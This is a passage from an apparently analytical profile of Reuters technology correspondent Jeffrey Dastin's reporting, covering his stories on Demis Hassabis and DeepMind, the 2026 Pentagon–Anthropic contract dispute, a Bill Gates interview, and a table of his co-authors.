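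Early in the story, Dastin called this a proposed "joint venture" and cited it as an example of Hassabis rejecting something that might have helped Google. The story's later description sounds more like a safety pact. It would have taken effect only when one company was close to AGI, and might have obliged DeepMind to share its most valuable work with a competitor. Hassabis may have been wrong to refuse, but it is hard to see how refusing cost Google money. Neither Google nor OpenAI answered questions about the talks.

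Dastin had stronger evidence that Hassabis wanted independence from Google. When Google reorganized under Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis tried to make DeepMind a separate unit, three people said. Alphabet executives, including Ruth Porat, refused because they considered AI too important and because DeepMind's only customer was Google. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, Hassabis and other leaders told staff they still planned to break away. People who knew about the effort said Hassabis believed AI would be developed responsibly only if DeepMind was free of Google's profit motive.

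Dastin took the financial figures from British company filings. In the five years to 2024, DeepMind reported more than $7.8 billion in revenue, all of it from other parts of Google that used its technology. It also spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's money on operating expenses. These figures don't show whether DeepMind was a good investment, because payments between parts of the same group are not market prices. The benefit to Google could also appear elsewhere, for instance in advertising sales on a search engine that DeepMind's models had improved.

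It is also hard to blame Hassabis for Google's slow start with chatbots. ChatGPT depends on the Transformer, a language model design that Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. According to the profile, those researchers worked at Google Brain, a U.S. group separate from DeepMind. Google merged the two under Hassabis only after ChatGPT had become a success.

Google executives defended Hassabis. James Manyika, a senior vice president, praised his ambition and said a typical response from Hassabis was, "Why not solve everything?" Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said Hassabis cared about the long term but was "delivering on the short term". The story included evidence of this. A Google image editor called Nano Banana had brought 13 million first-time users to the company's Gemini app in four days that September, and Alphabet's share price had just reached a record. Google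 denied that a Nobel Prize had ever been "an end in itself", although three people told Dastin that Hassabis had made one a business objective. Hassabis shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, which DeepMind released to scientists for free.

Nine months after the profile, on August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cited two people who said that Google had not forced him out and that he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive instead of a visionary scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been taking over his daily work on the Gemini models, succeeded him. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the changes to employees as new roles. Google's *Featured authors* lists Hassabis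 as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet.

This fits Dastin's portrait of a man more interested in science than in products. But Dastin wrote in November 2025 that Hassabis was "now in greater control" of Alphabet's AI efforts, and if Albergotti's sources were right, Hassabis had by then been handing over day-to-day duties for several months. The two accounts could both be true, since an executive can have more formal authority while delegating more of the daily work.

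### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On January 29, 2026, Reuters published *Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use, sources say*, an exclusive by Seetharaman, Jeans and Dastin. Three anonymous sources said that the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over safeguards that would stop the government from using Anthropic's technology to target weapons autonomously or conduct surveillance inside the United States. Six anonymous sources said that talks under a contract worth up to $200 million had reached a standstill.

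Anthropic's representatives had told officials they were concerned that its tools could help spy on Americans or assist in targeting weapons without enough human oversight. Pentagon officials did not accept that a supplier could set such limits. They argued that they should be free to use commercial AI in any way that complied with US law, regardless of a company's own policies, a position that matched a department memo from January 9.

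Neither side could easily do without the other. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and the dispute threatened the national security business it had worked hard to win. The Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's help to get what it wanted, because the company trains its models to avoid steps that might lead to harm, and its own staff would have to adapt them for military use.

Anthropic said publicly that it was in "productive discussions" about continuing its work for the government, which is hard to reconcile with a standstill. The Defense Department did not immediately comment, so its position in the story comes from the memo and anonymous sources. The story also mentions Amodei's criticism of fatal shootings of US citizens protesting immigration enforcement in Minneapolis. That criticism helps explain Anthropic's poor relations with the Trump administration, but it was not part of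 the contract dispute.

The administration then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company sued with public support from Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, according to the newsletter This Week in NLP. This Week in NLP (2026) also reported that by early May the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven other AI companies to use their technology on classified networks.

### Current role and co-authors

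Dastin is a technology correspondent in Reuters' San Francisco bureau, according to Prowly. He was still reporting from the city on August 26, 2026, when Reuters published his interview with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Gates hoped to meet President Xi Jinping, tentatively in November, and thought China might restrict the release of dangerous AI models if the United States did so first. He also wanted countries to monitor whether AI could help carry out biological attacks, and suggested reserving up to 40% of current jobs for humans.

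Unlike the OpenAI and Pentagon stories, the interview relies on a named source. Readers can be sure Gates holds these views, but his prediction about China is only an opinion. China's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters. Dastin also reported that Gates's foundation works with Anthropic and OpenAI, which is relevant to Gates's comments on regulating them.

Dastin has worked with many colleagues but does not seem to have a regular partner. Excluding the Intel report, seven shared bylines from 2015 to 2026 include nine co-authors, and only Paresh Dave appears twice.

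| Co-author | Stories with Dastin | What the co-author covered |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria Bryan | Hoverboard bans (2015) | Airlines and travel in Europe |
| Paresh Dave | Google's research review (2020); Clearview AI in Ukraine (2022) | Google and other technology companies |
| Chris Kirkham | Amazon's US lobbying (2021) | Corporate investigations |
| Aditya Kalra | Amazon's US lobbying (2021) | Companies in India |
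| Steve Stecklow | Amazon in China (2021) | Investigations, from London |
| Anna Tong | OpenAI letter (2023) | Technology industry, from San Francisco |
| Krystal Hu | OpenAI letter (2023) | Startups and venture capital |
| Deepa Seetharaman | Pentagon and Anthropic (2026) | AI, especially OpenAI |
| David Jeans | Pentagon and Anthropic (2026) | Defense, from Washington |

These seven stories are a small part of his output, so a fuller count could reveal a more frequent co-author. He wrote some of his best-known pieces alone, including the one about Amazon's recruiting tool.

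Tong, one of Dastin's co-authors on the AI beat, worked at Google, as a product manager at startups, and as a data editor at the San Francisco Standard before joining Reuters in 2023, according to INSEAD's *Anna Tong*. Seetharaman, another co-author, began at Reuters, where she covered e-commerce and other subjects, then spent a decade at the Wall Street Journal covering Facebook and later AI, according to the National Press Foundation.
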